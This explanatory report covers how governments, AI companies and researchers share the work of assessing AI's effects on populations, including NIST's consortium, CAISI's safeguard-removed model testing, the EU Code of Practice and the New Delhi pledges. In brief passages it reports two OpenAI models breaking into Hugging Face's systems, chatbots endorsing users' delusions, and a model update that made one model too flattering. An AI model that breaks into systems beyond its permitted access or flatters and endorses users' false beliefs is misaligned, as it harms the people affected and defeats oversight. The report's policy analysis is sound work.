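# Public-private partnerships for assessing AI's effects on populations: how they are governed and who takes part

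## What does it take to assess AI's effects on a population?

Governments, companies, universities and charities have begun to study together how artificial intelligence (AI) affects large groups of people, such as workers, patients, schoolchildren and speakers of minority languages. These efforts are a form of public-private partnership, in which public bodies and private organisations share a task over several years. AI's effects extend well beyond the people who choose to use it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports that two-thirds of US teenagers have used AI chatbots, and that algorithms may decide insurance claims or set emergency-room waits for people who have never used AI. Epidemiology, the study of health and disease across populations, has established ways of studying tobacco, diet and air pollution, but not yet AI.

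### What counts as a population-level effect

A population-level effect is a change in the health, work, learning, rights or living conditions of a group of people, measured across the whole group. If a teenager harms herself after months of talking to a chatbot, her case may be a warning, but it cannot show whether chatbots raise self-harm among teenagers. Some teenagers harmed themselves before chatbots existed, and chatbots may have helped others avoid harming themselves. To measure the effect, researchers need to know how many teenagers use chatbots, how many harm themselves, and how the rate among users compares with the rate those same teenagers would have had without a chatbot.

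Nobody can observe that last rate, so researchers use a comparison group in its place, but a clean one is hard to find for AI. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which is a person's own use of AI tools, and ambient exposure, which reaches people through the news feeds, search rankings and official decisions that algorithms shape, whether or not they chose it. A teenager with no chatbot account may have a best friend who passes on a chatbot's advice. Exposure also changes during a study as companies update their models, and it differs between users because chatbots adapt to each one. For these reasons, Parikh and colleagues think short laboratory experiments are a poor guide to the effects of years of use, and compare such experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

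Effects may also differ between groups. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 30% of Black respondents used AI for health purposes, compared with 17% of all respondents. The subgroups are small, so the figures are only suggestive. But if such use helps or harms people, Black Americans will probably be affected first, and a national average could hide that.

Testing a model is different from assessing its effects on a population. A tester puts prompts to an AI system and scores the replies, as *SAFE-Teen* (2026) does for chatbot safety in adolescents' mental health conversations. The score describes the chatbot's replies, but not how many teenagers have such conversations, how long the conversations last or what the teenagers do afterwards. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that a new version of GPT-5 behaved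 as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company also warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because its staff choose the conversations for their difficulty.

An algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of who may gain or suffer from one AI system, comes closer. An organisation carries it out before or during the system's use, and some laws now require it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) traced the method back to environmental, fiscal and human rights assessments, which compare a project with a world in which the project does not happen. They warn that the "impacts" these assessments record are stand-ins for harms. For example, an environmental assessment estimates the pollutants in a river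 but may never measure the harm, which is illness among people who drink from it.

Sound assessments of individual AI products also do not show how AI affects a population as a whole. A teenager, for example, may use three companies' chatbots in a week and a fourth system at school. An assessment does not change anything by itself, either. Metcalf and colleagues argue that it produces accountability only if a separate body, which they call a forum, can demand changes. In a human rights assessment, the company that commissions the study usually also decides how to respond to the findings.

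### Why the numbers have to be so large

Here is the teenager question with invented rates. Suppose that in one year 1 in 1,000 teenagers who do not use chatbots harm themselves badly enough to need hospital treatment, and that chatbot use raises the rate by a tenth, to 1.1 in 1,000. How many teenagers would researchers have to follow to notice? Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

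n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level: if chatbots made no difference, researchers would still raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power: if the rise is real, they would detect it four times in five. With the invented rates,

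n = 7.85 × [0.000999 + 0.001099] ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 1,650,000

So the study needs about 1.65 million users and 1.65 million non-users. Even then, the finding would rest on about 165 extra cases, with roughly 1,810 among users and 1,650 among non-users. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small effects take far more people to detect than large ones. The same formula gives the following figures for other scenarios.

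| What the researchers compare | Rates per 1,000 a year | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use doubles the rate | 1.0 and 2.0 | about 23,500 |
| Chatbot use raises the rate by half | 1.0 and 1.5 | about 78,000 |
| Chatbot use raises the rate by a tenth | 1.0 and 1.1 | about 1.65 million |
| The same tenth, but a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other | 1.02 and 1.08 | about 4.6 million |
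| The same tenth among the one teenager in five who uses chatbots, when nobody knows which ones | 1.00 and 1.02 | about 40 million |

The last two rows show how poor exposure data increases the number of teenagers a study needs. If researchers can only ask teenagers about their use, some will answer wrongly and be put in the wrong group, and the study must be nearly three times as large. If researchers know nothing about individual use, they can only compare all teenagers in one place or year with all teenagers in another. A 10% rise among a fifth of them is then a 2% rise overall, and detecting it would take far more teenagers than the United States has.

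Survey estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support, and so would count as exposed in a study, vary widely. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of US adolescents use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed. In England, the share who had turned to chatbots for mental health support was nearly 3%, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*. These figures may both be right, since the countries and the survey questions differ, but a study using the US measure would classify about six times as large a share of teenagers as exposed as a study using the English one.

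Another problem, which a large sample doesn't solve, is that unhappy teenagers may be the ones who seek out chatbots. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of a related question, depression, that tries to address this. Researchers would enrol 13- to 17-year-olds with no earlier diagnosis of depression and follow them for 12 months. They would measure chatbot use through self-reports and app-usage logs, and adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships. If a tenth of the teenagers drop out, the self-harm study above needs to start with about 1.83 million per group.

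### What each party holds

In the self-harm study, AI companies hold the exposure data, and governments and health services hold the outcome data. The strongest design requires linking each person's exposure and outcome data.

A company's usage data are its own records of how people use its AI system, and the company usually releases them only as anonymised totals. In the best-known example, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users at the end of that year, that is nearly 1.3 million people a week. No outsider could have produced this estimate, but OpenAI cautions that because such events are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the result considerably, and that its detection system has to flag some false cases to catch enough real ones. Usage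 data also cover only users, a more serious limitation that Parikh and colleagues compare to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how much outsiders depend on such releases. They asked how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. News-based records were nearly useless for this. After removing duplicates and general reports, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. So they combined OpenAI's 0.15% with the company's own ratings of its models' replies and with web traffic figures, and assumed that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT.

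They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad replies in about 2.4 million and 4 million respectively. By these numbers, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad replies grew. Mengesha and colleagues give that reading a weight of only 59%, and give 32% to the possibility that the trends cannot be told apart. Google had published no comparable share for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. The estimate counts replies, so it does not measure how many people came to harm.

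Companies also control the product. When a company changes a safety filter, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare people's health before and after it. To do this, they need to know the date of the change and which users it reached, and the company has that information.

Governments hold hospital and death records, school results, employment statistics and the census figures needed to turn counts into rates. They can also compel disclosure. By October 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into chatbots and young people's mental health. With AI, however, governments have used both the records and this power sparingly. As of spring 2026, Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. The AI incident reporting rules that Mengesha and colleagues reviewed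 in the European Union, California and New York are narrow, and none provides a combined public record of the reports. For medicines and pollution, by contrast, governments require reporting that gives researchers a source of data independent of the manufacturer.

Researchers contribute methods for following large groups over years, choosing fair comparisons, and separating the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people turned to it. Their record on social media, the nearest precedent, is mixed. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact* reports the argument of Karen Mansfield and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute that research on social media and young people's mental health produced inconsistent results, included few long-term or causal studies, and too often treated social media as one isolated cause.

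Part of the problem was access to data. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, points out that companies have little incentive to share data with people who may criticise their products, and that one person's social media data always expose other people's. She thinks chatbots are easier to study, because a conversation involves a single user, who can export it and donate it to researchers. Her firm advises AI companies. Donated logs would contain real conversations, a clear gain over invented prompts. But people who donate are not a random sample, and recruiting 3.3 million of them would be difficult.

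Affected people often know of a harm before anyone has measured it. The Human Line Project, a support group for people whose mental health suffered in connection with chatbots, put a form on its website in August 2025. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the 185 usable reports received by February 2026, 95 from the people concerned and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Relatives and others mentioned loss of insight, meaning that the person could no longer recognise the illness, far more often than the people concerned did, which is a good reason to ask families as well as users.

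Morrin and colleagues present the reports as an early signal and say that they show neither how common such harm is nor whether chatbots caused it. People chose to report, and nobody verified the accounts. The researchers noticed that the harm tended to begin in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made one of its models too flattering. The update may have contributed, or the timing might only reflect growing use. OpenAI's logs could help distinguish these explanations.

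### What developers and outsiders publish now

Developers and outside evaluators already publish many reports separately. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the first large count of these in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They collected 186 reports that developers had issued with new models, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who also tested rivals' models. They scored each report and source on seven types of impact, where 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to make sense of the result. They also interviewed ten people who work for model developers.

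Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the study's design. A developer's report scores 0 for every type of impact it omits, but Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for work on each type, so outsiders who ignored a topic weren't counted in its average. The breakdown by type is more informative than these averages.

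| Type of impact | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Outside results in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

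Many outsiders assess effects that they can test with only a model and some prompts. Fewer assess effects that depend on information held by the developer, and none assess working conditions, because only the developer knows who labelled the data and on what terms. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, though their earlier reports had shown that such reporting was possible. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

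Reuel and colleagues recorded whether reports existed and how detailed they were, but did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. Some of the researchers had also worked on models or evaluations in the sample. The more important limit for the teenager question, which they acknowledge, is that they left effects on people and society out of scope. All seven types describe a model or how it was made, so the dataset's 1,388 outside results on sensitive content don't show what happened to the people who read that content.

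### Partnerships and the seven decisions

An assessment partnership is a standing arrangement in which government bodies, companies and others share the work of measuring or judging AI's effects. In public finance, "public-private partnership" usually means a long contract under which a firm builds and runs a road, a hospital or a data centre and recovers its costs from fees or public payments. Under such a contract, the government specifies the product in advance and can see whether the firm has delivered it. An assessment partnership produces findings, which nobody can specify in advance and which may damage one of the partners. Unlike a firm paid to build a road, that partner may have a reason to hope the findings never appear.

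Existing partnerships take several forms. Government institutes write assessment methods with companies and civil society organisations, which are independent groups such as charities, unions and patient groups. AI companies release totals from their usage data, sometimes under a public pledge, or pay outside researchers to study their products. Aviation and medicine have long pooled safety records from competing companies, and some people propose the same for AI. Several US bills would license private assessors to check AI systems. Non-profits also bring the parties together to work on one topic, as Partnership on AI did with the workshop that led to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).

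A partnership's label is little help in working out who runs it. It is more useful to know who makes each of seven decisions, which is what "decision rights" refers to here.

- Questions: who decides that a study will ask about self-harm, and not only about homework or productivity.
- Money: who pays, and whether the payer can stop when the results become awkward.
- Data: who keeps the records, and who else may see them or link them to others.
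- Method: who settles what counts as exposure, as harm and as a fair comparison.
- Review: who checks the work before anyone relies on it.
- Publication: who can delay, edit or block the results.
- Action: who has to respond to the findings, and what happens if they don't.

The Human Line Project study is already a small partnership, though it includes no government body or AI company. The support group wrote the questions and removed identifying details from the answers. King's College London chose the coding method and did the analysis, under an agreement that limited use of the data to this non-commercial study. A Wellcome Trust fellowship supported the lead researcher, and the funder had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers declared unrelated funding from OpenAI, and the head of the support group is a co-author. It is clear who was responsible for most of the decisions,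 but the arrangement does not oblige OpenAI or any regulator to respond to the reports, 68% of which involve ChatGPT.

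## How do governments write assessment methods with companies and civil society?

Governments usually invite companies and civil society organisations to help write assessment methods. Measuring how chatbots affect teenagers, for example, first requires definitions of exposure and harm that both companies and health services will accept.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, has worked on ways of measuring AI with more than 280 organisations in its AI Consortium. Five AI companies let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre inside NIST, test their models under separate two-party agreements. About 1,000 participants helped to draft the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how the makers of models like those behind ChatGPT can comply with the EU's AI Act. Governments did not design these arrangements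 to measure AI's effects on populations, but each could help someone who wanted to do so.

| Decision | NIST AI Consortium | CAISI testing agreements | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | NIST, following government priorities | CAISI and the company, mostly on national security | Lawmakers in outline, then 13 independent experts |
| Money | NIST pays its staff; members cover their own costs | Taxpayers, about $10 million a year for the whole centre | The Commission paid for the drafting; companies pay for assessments |
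| Data | Members, who choose what to contribute | The company | The company, but the EU's AI Office can demand access |
| Method | Task groups draft; private standards bodies finish some of the texts | CAISI, working with the company | The experts set the steps; each company picks its tests |
| Review | NIST | CAISI and the company | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for some models |
| Publication | NIST, which also controls what members say about the consortium | The government | Companies publish summaries of some reports |
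| Action | Nobody has to act | The company may change the model | The AI Office can order changes, restrict a model or impose a fine |

### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST develops ways to measure things, from the mass of a kilogram to the security of software. It does not regulate companies, and most of its guidance is voluntary. In November 2023 it announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which started work in January 2024 and brought together more than 280 organisations. In the original call, which GovForum (2025) reposted, NIST asked for help with "safe and trustworthy" AI systems and expected much of the research to concern ways of evaluating AI and making it safer.

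On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and widened its scope. The NIST AI Consortium now works on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, and its aims include promoting US-developed AI. FedScoop described the change as part of a shift in approach under President Trump. By 20 October the application page had changed again, and NIST now uses it to ask for help with a measurement science for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. NIST says much of the earlier work will continue, and the list of six task groups is a better guide than the new name to whether the research has changed.

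- The testing and evaluation group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then submits to private standards bodies.
- The annotation group builds a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI.
- The measurement methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the way people evaluate AI.
- The group on bias effects and limitations works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information. Its goal is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models.
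- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares ways of measuring risks in those fields.

Only the ARIA group comes close to studying how AI affects people. NIST began the programme in 2024 with three levels of testing. Testers first check whether a model can do what its maker claims, then try to make it misbehave (red teaming). At the third level, field testing, ordinary people use the application much as they would at home, and annotators label the recorded conversations for signs of risk.

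Field testing would help with the teenager question in a way that scripted prompts cannot, because real people change what they type in response to the chatbot. A field test with a few hundred people is far too small to detect a rise in self-harm, but ARIA could realistically supply an agreed definition of a harmful conversation, and researchers with larger datasets could then count the conversations that meet it. This would be useful because Mengesha and colleagues had to borrow OpenAI's definition for their estimate.

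#### What membership asks of a community group

An organisation that wants to join sends a letter describing the role it would play, its expertise, and the products or data it would bring. NIST screens the applicants and selects from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It reviews new letters about twice a year. Foreign organisations may apply.

Each successful applicant then signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard US contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on the same research. The law allows the laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and services to the partner, but no money. A large company can easily afford to assign an employee to a task group for a year, but a tenants' association would have to find money for the salary elsewhere.

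According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only legal entities can join the consortium, and each must name in its agreement everyone who contributes, even informally or briefly. An individual, such as a mother whose son came to harm after months of using a chatbot, could take part only if a member organisation added her to its agreement, and she could not start until NIST returned the signed amendment. Some other bodies appoint individuals, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose experts serve in a personal capacity.

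The list of expected contributions also favours technical organisations. NIST wants expertise in areas such as data documentation, security vulnerabilities and testing methods, along with models, infrastructure and workshop space. The list includes psychometrics, the measurement of mental states and abilities, and economic analysis, both of which would help a population study. It omits knowledge of what it is like to live with a system's decisions. A support group such as the Human Line Project might still qualify, because it holds reports of harm that no company or agency has collected, but it would have to present those reports as data and itself as a technical contributor.

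Civil society groups joined at the start. NIST's first list of about 225 members, published in February 2024, included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), UnidosUS (a Latino civil rights organisation), the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI, alongside companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Palantir. By a rough count, about a dozen members spoke for workers, minorities, consumers or people who depend on public benefits. There were more than half as many banks. The list included hospitals and universities but no patients' organisation or parents' group.

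Members also accept limits on what they say publicly about the consortium. The amended agreement contains a short approved statement, and NIST tells members to make no others, though they may repost its announcements. Members who plan an outside article, such as a newspaper opinion piece, are to send the draft to NIST staff to review and clear.

There is a sensible reason for some of these limits on public statements. The approved statement includes a reminder that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products, and without such a rule companies would surely advertise their membership as an endorsement. But campaign groups depend on public statements far more than software companies do. Suppose a union wants a task group to study the algorithms that set warehouse workers' pace, and the other members refuse. The union can still criticise the algorithms, but if it tells a reporter that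 it raised the matter in the consortium and was refused, it appears to break its agreement. NIST could have banned companies from advertising their membership and still let members disagree in public.

Outsiders would struggle to spot the omission. NIST gives the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members. If some members take up national security research, they do so in separate groups, and NIST alone decides who may join, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. The zero drafts still have to pass through private standards bodies, where delegates meet over several years to write the text that companies eventually follow. Large companies can afford to send delegates to every meeting, but most charities cannot. A community group may therefore influence the first draft of a testing standard but have no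 delegate present when others finish it.

The British government has set up a similar consortium with a narrower task. It is meant to prepare the people who assess AI, whereas NIST's concentrates on how to measure it. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) dates the launch to June 2026, in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing. "Assurance" here means checking an AI system and telling others how far they can trust it. A government roadmap of September 2025 had proposed that a consortium prepare a code of ethics for people who do this work, a description of the skills they need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. The guidance on information could matter most for population-level effects, since assessors who cannot see usage data can only test the model. However, the consortium's stated aims are trust,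 responsible adoption and economic growth, much like NIST's, and a code of ethics for assessors gives affected people no say over what the assessors look for.

### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present role in June 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes that role as writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

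The centre does its most sensitive work under agreements with one company at a time. NIST announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that by then the centre had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Under these agreements, a company generally gives the centre's staff access to a model before releasing it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, a developer may supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The staff try to find out how the model could help someone with hostile aims, and they can report their findings while the company can still change the model. They may also test it again after release. Companies take part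 voluntarily, and the centre cannot stop a release.

Removing the safeguards makes sense for this purpose. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still know a good deal about them, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal, so testers want to measure the knowledge directly. Removing them would be a mistake for the teenager question, because a model without safeguards would behave worse than anything on the market. Testers there need to study the product teenagers actually use, with its safeguards in place, and measure how often those safeguards fail in the third month of nightly conversations.

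Testing a model also takes different evidence from assessing its effects on people. A few chemists and a good set of problems may be enough to learn whether a model can help someone make a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) described one such set, DualChem, which the company Scale AI made to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. Like any test of a model, DualChem cannot show what happens to the people who use one.

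This narrow focus is defensible. Government scientists have classified knowledge about weapons that no company or university can match. The centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so it makes sense to start with the tests that only a government can run. Some security risks would also affect whole populations if they occurred, such as a cyberattack that closes a region's hospitals. The tests estimate whether such an event is possible, but they don't cover the effects already spread across millions of users, and no other US agency has comparable agreements for studying those.

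The results go to the government and the company. In late 2024 the centre, then under its old name, and the British institute published some of them in joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The arrangement did not require the centre to keep publishing, and it later stopped. In August 2026 members of Congress asked why.

The centre may no longer make this choice itself. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News carried a similar account from two anonymous former officials and added that the centre had no permanent head. One director had served for days and his successor for a few months. Critics fear that White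 House staff could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the findings had changed, because they are no longer public.

The White House's rules for testing are equally hard to examine. On 3 August 2026, it announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Some secrecy protects the public, since a detailed test of whether models help with weapons could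 teach people what to ask. Publishing who runs the tests, when they run them and what happens if a model does badly seems less dangerous. The US government already crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses them to set safety standards.

OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and the companies have not been pushing to weaken it, at least in public. This may reflect good faith, a preference for a friendly federal tester over the licensed private assessors that several US bills propose, or both.

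### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's arrangement differs from both American ones because it is backed by law. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", have extra duties. The duties are broad, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the Code describes what they involve. Companies that sign and follow the Code have a recognised way of showing that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show it by other means.

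The drafting took about a year. On 30 July 2024 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, invited people to take part. About 1,000 participants joined, including model providers, smaller firms that build on their models, academics, rights holders and civil society organisations. They first met online at the end of September and divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair the groups and write the drafts. It also ran a written consultation, which drew more than 400 replies.

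The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. After each draft, participants sent written comments and met again. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, two months after the deadline in the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The Commission invited only model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to every participant. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, objected in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies a structural advantage. They said civil society participants were limited to large online meetings, where they typed questions into an app and voted for each other's questions.

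The Commission explained at the outset that it was holding the workshops because providers would have to carry out the Code, so the chairs needed to hear from them in detail. The Act similarly allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Companies have knowledge that drafters need, such as whether a proposed test is feasible before each release, and a chair can learn more from talking with ten engineers than from reading hundreds of written comments. But the same reasoning would justify workshops for people who know about harm, such as clinicians or discrimination lawyers. The chairs were also free to reject what companies told them. Without minutes of the workshops, it is very difficult to show whether they led to a particular change.

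One change mattered a great deal for population-level effects. Earlier drafts had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every provider of a powerful model must assess. The draft of March 2025 moved it to a list of risks that providers could consider. Rights groups protested, and so did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final Code names four risks that every such provider must assess:

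- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which includes the strategic distortion of large populations' beliefs or behaviour

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The provider makes the first judgement about whether such a risk exists. A company that did not consider its chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health a systemic risk would not have to study it, unless the AI Office disagreed.

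The Code is more useful for individual cases. Signatories with the most powerful models must tell the AI Office within 10 days if they have reason to think a model caused a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. This means a public authority no longer has to rely on journalists for such reports. The AI Office cannot calculate a rate of harm from them, though, and the public does not see them.

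Organisations of authors, performers and publishers said in July 2025 that the chairs had largely ignored their comments on copyright, even though rights holders had taken part from the beginning. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. These opposing complaints could mean that the chairs found a middle position or that companies won on some chapters and lost on others, and counting complaints is not enough to tell which.

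By 1 August 2025 the Commission listed about two dozen signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Civil society organisations do not sign because the Code contains no commitments for them.

#### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties applied for a year without penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office can also demand documents and order a company to correct a problem.

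On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

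It is uncertain how much the AI Office can do with its powers. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes him as calling on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

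The same report describes a complaint tool that gives affected people a direct way to take part, which neither American arrangement does. Any person or organisation can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach of the rules it enforces. Firms that build on others' models and whistleblowers who work with providers have separate channels. A parents' group could use the tool to report that a company had ignored a known risk to teenagers, but it could not require the company to run a study. It would also need evidence of a breach, which is usually in the company's records.

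The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, school admissions and decisions about public benefits, and these cover many of the AI systems that affect people who never chose to use them. The rules also require many public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

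## Can companies' records of AI use show what AI does to people?

The EU's AI Office can demand a company's records to check whether it follows the law. To study a population, researchers need regular public figures on how people use AI, and in February 2026 a group of companies promised to publish some. India's government announced the promise in New Delhi, at the fourth in a series of international AI summits. The first, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, was about extreme risks from advanced models. The subject widened over the next two summits, and the New Delhi summit focused on AI's real-world impact (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

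### The New Delhi pledges

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are two voluntary pledges. Under the first, companies will publish statistical findings from anonymised and aggregated usage data to inform policy on "the impact of AI on jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation" (official wording, reproduced in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). Under the second, companies will improve how they test AI systems in different languages and cultural settings. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that they will work with governments and local groups on test material for under-represented languages, but that each company can choose its own tools and methods.

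According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, introduced "two significant commitments" and then read out four, but the third and fourth only repeat parts of the second. Sources also disagree on the number of signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, counts thirteen. The Asia Group's list includes no Chinese developer, nor xAI or Mistral, which both signed at least part of the EU's Code. It does include Meta, which refused to sign the Code. Promising to publish statistics of its own choosing commits a company to much less than signing the Code does.

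The companies are to publish their findings by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. They may do so directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*). The government's description of the pledge does not specify a minimum sample, shared definitions or a schedule for later reports, so a company could probably fulfill the pledge with one short document.

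The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which grew out of an agreement among the G7 countries. Companies that use it describe how they govern AI and manage its risks. According to Brookings, the OECD receives these reports, publishes them and analyses them together. Reports that reached the OECD by 1 September 2026 go into its next review, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A company could use this channel to report that it has published a usage study, but the OECD would not check the study's figures against the company's logs. In *Building Momentum*, Partnership on AI promises to track what companies and governments have done about the commitments from every summit, which might at least show who has published nothing.

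Anthropic lists its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models for work, under the New Delhi pledges. It had published six editions by 23 July 2026, but it started the series a year before the summit. At most two editions followed the pledge, because Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026), published three days before the announcement, already draws on the fourth. Anthropic would probably have published the later editions anyway. The pledge should have more effect on companies that had no such series, and their progress can be judged at Geneva.

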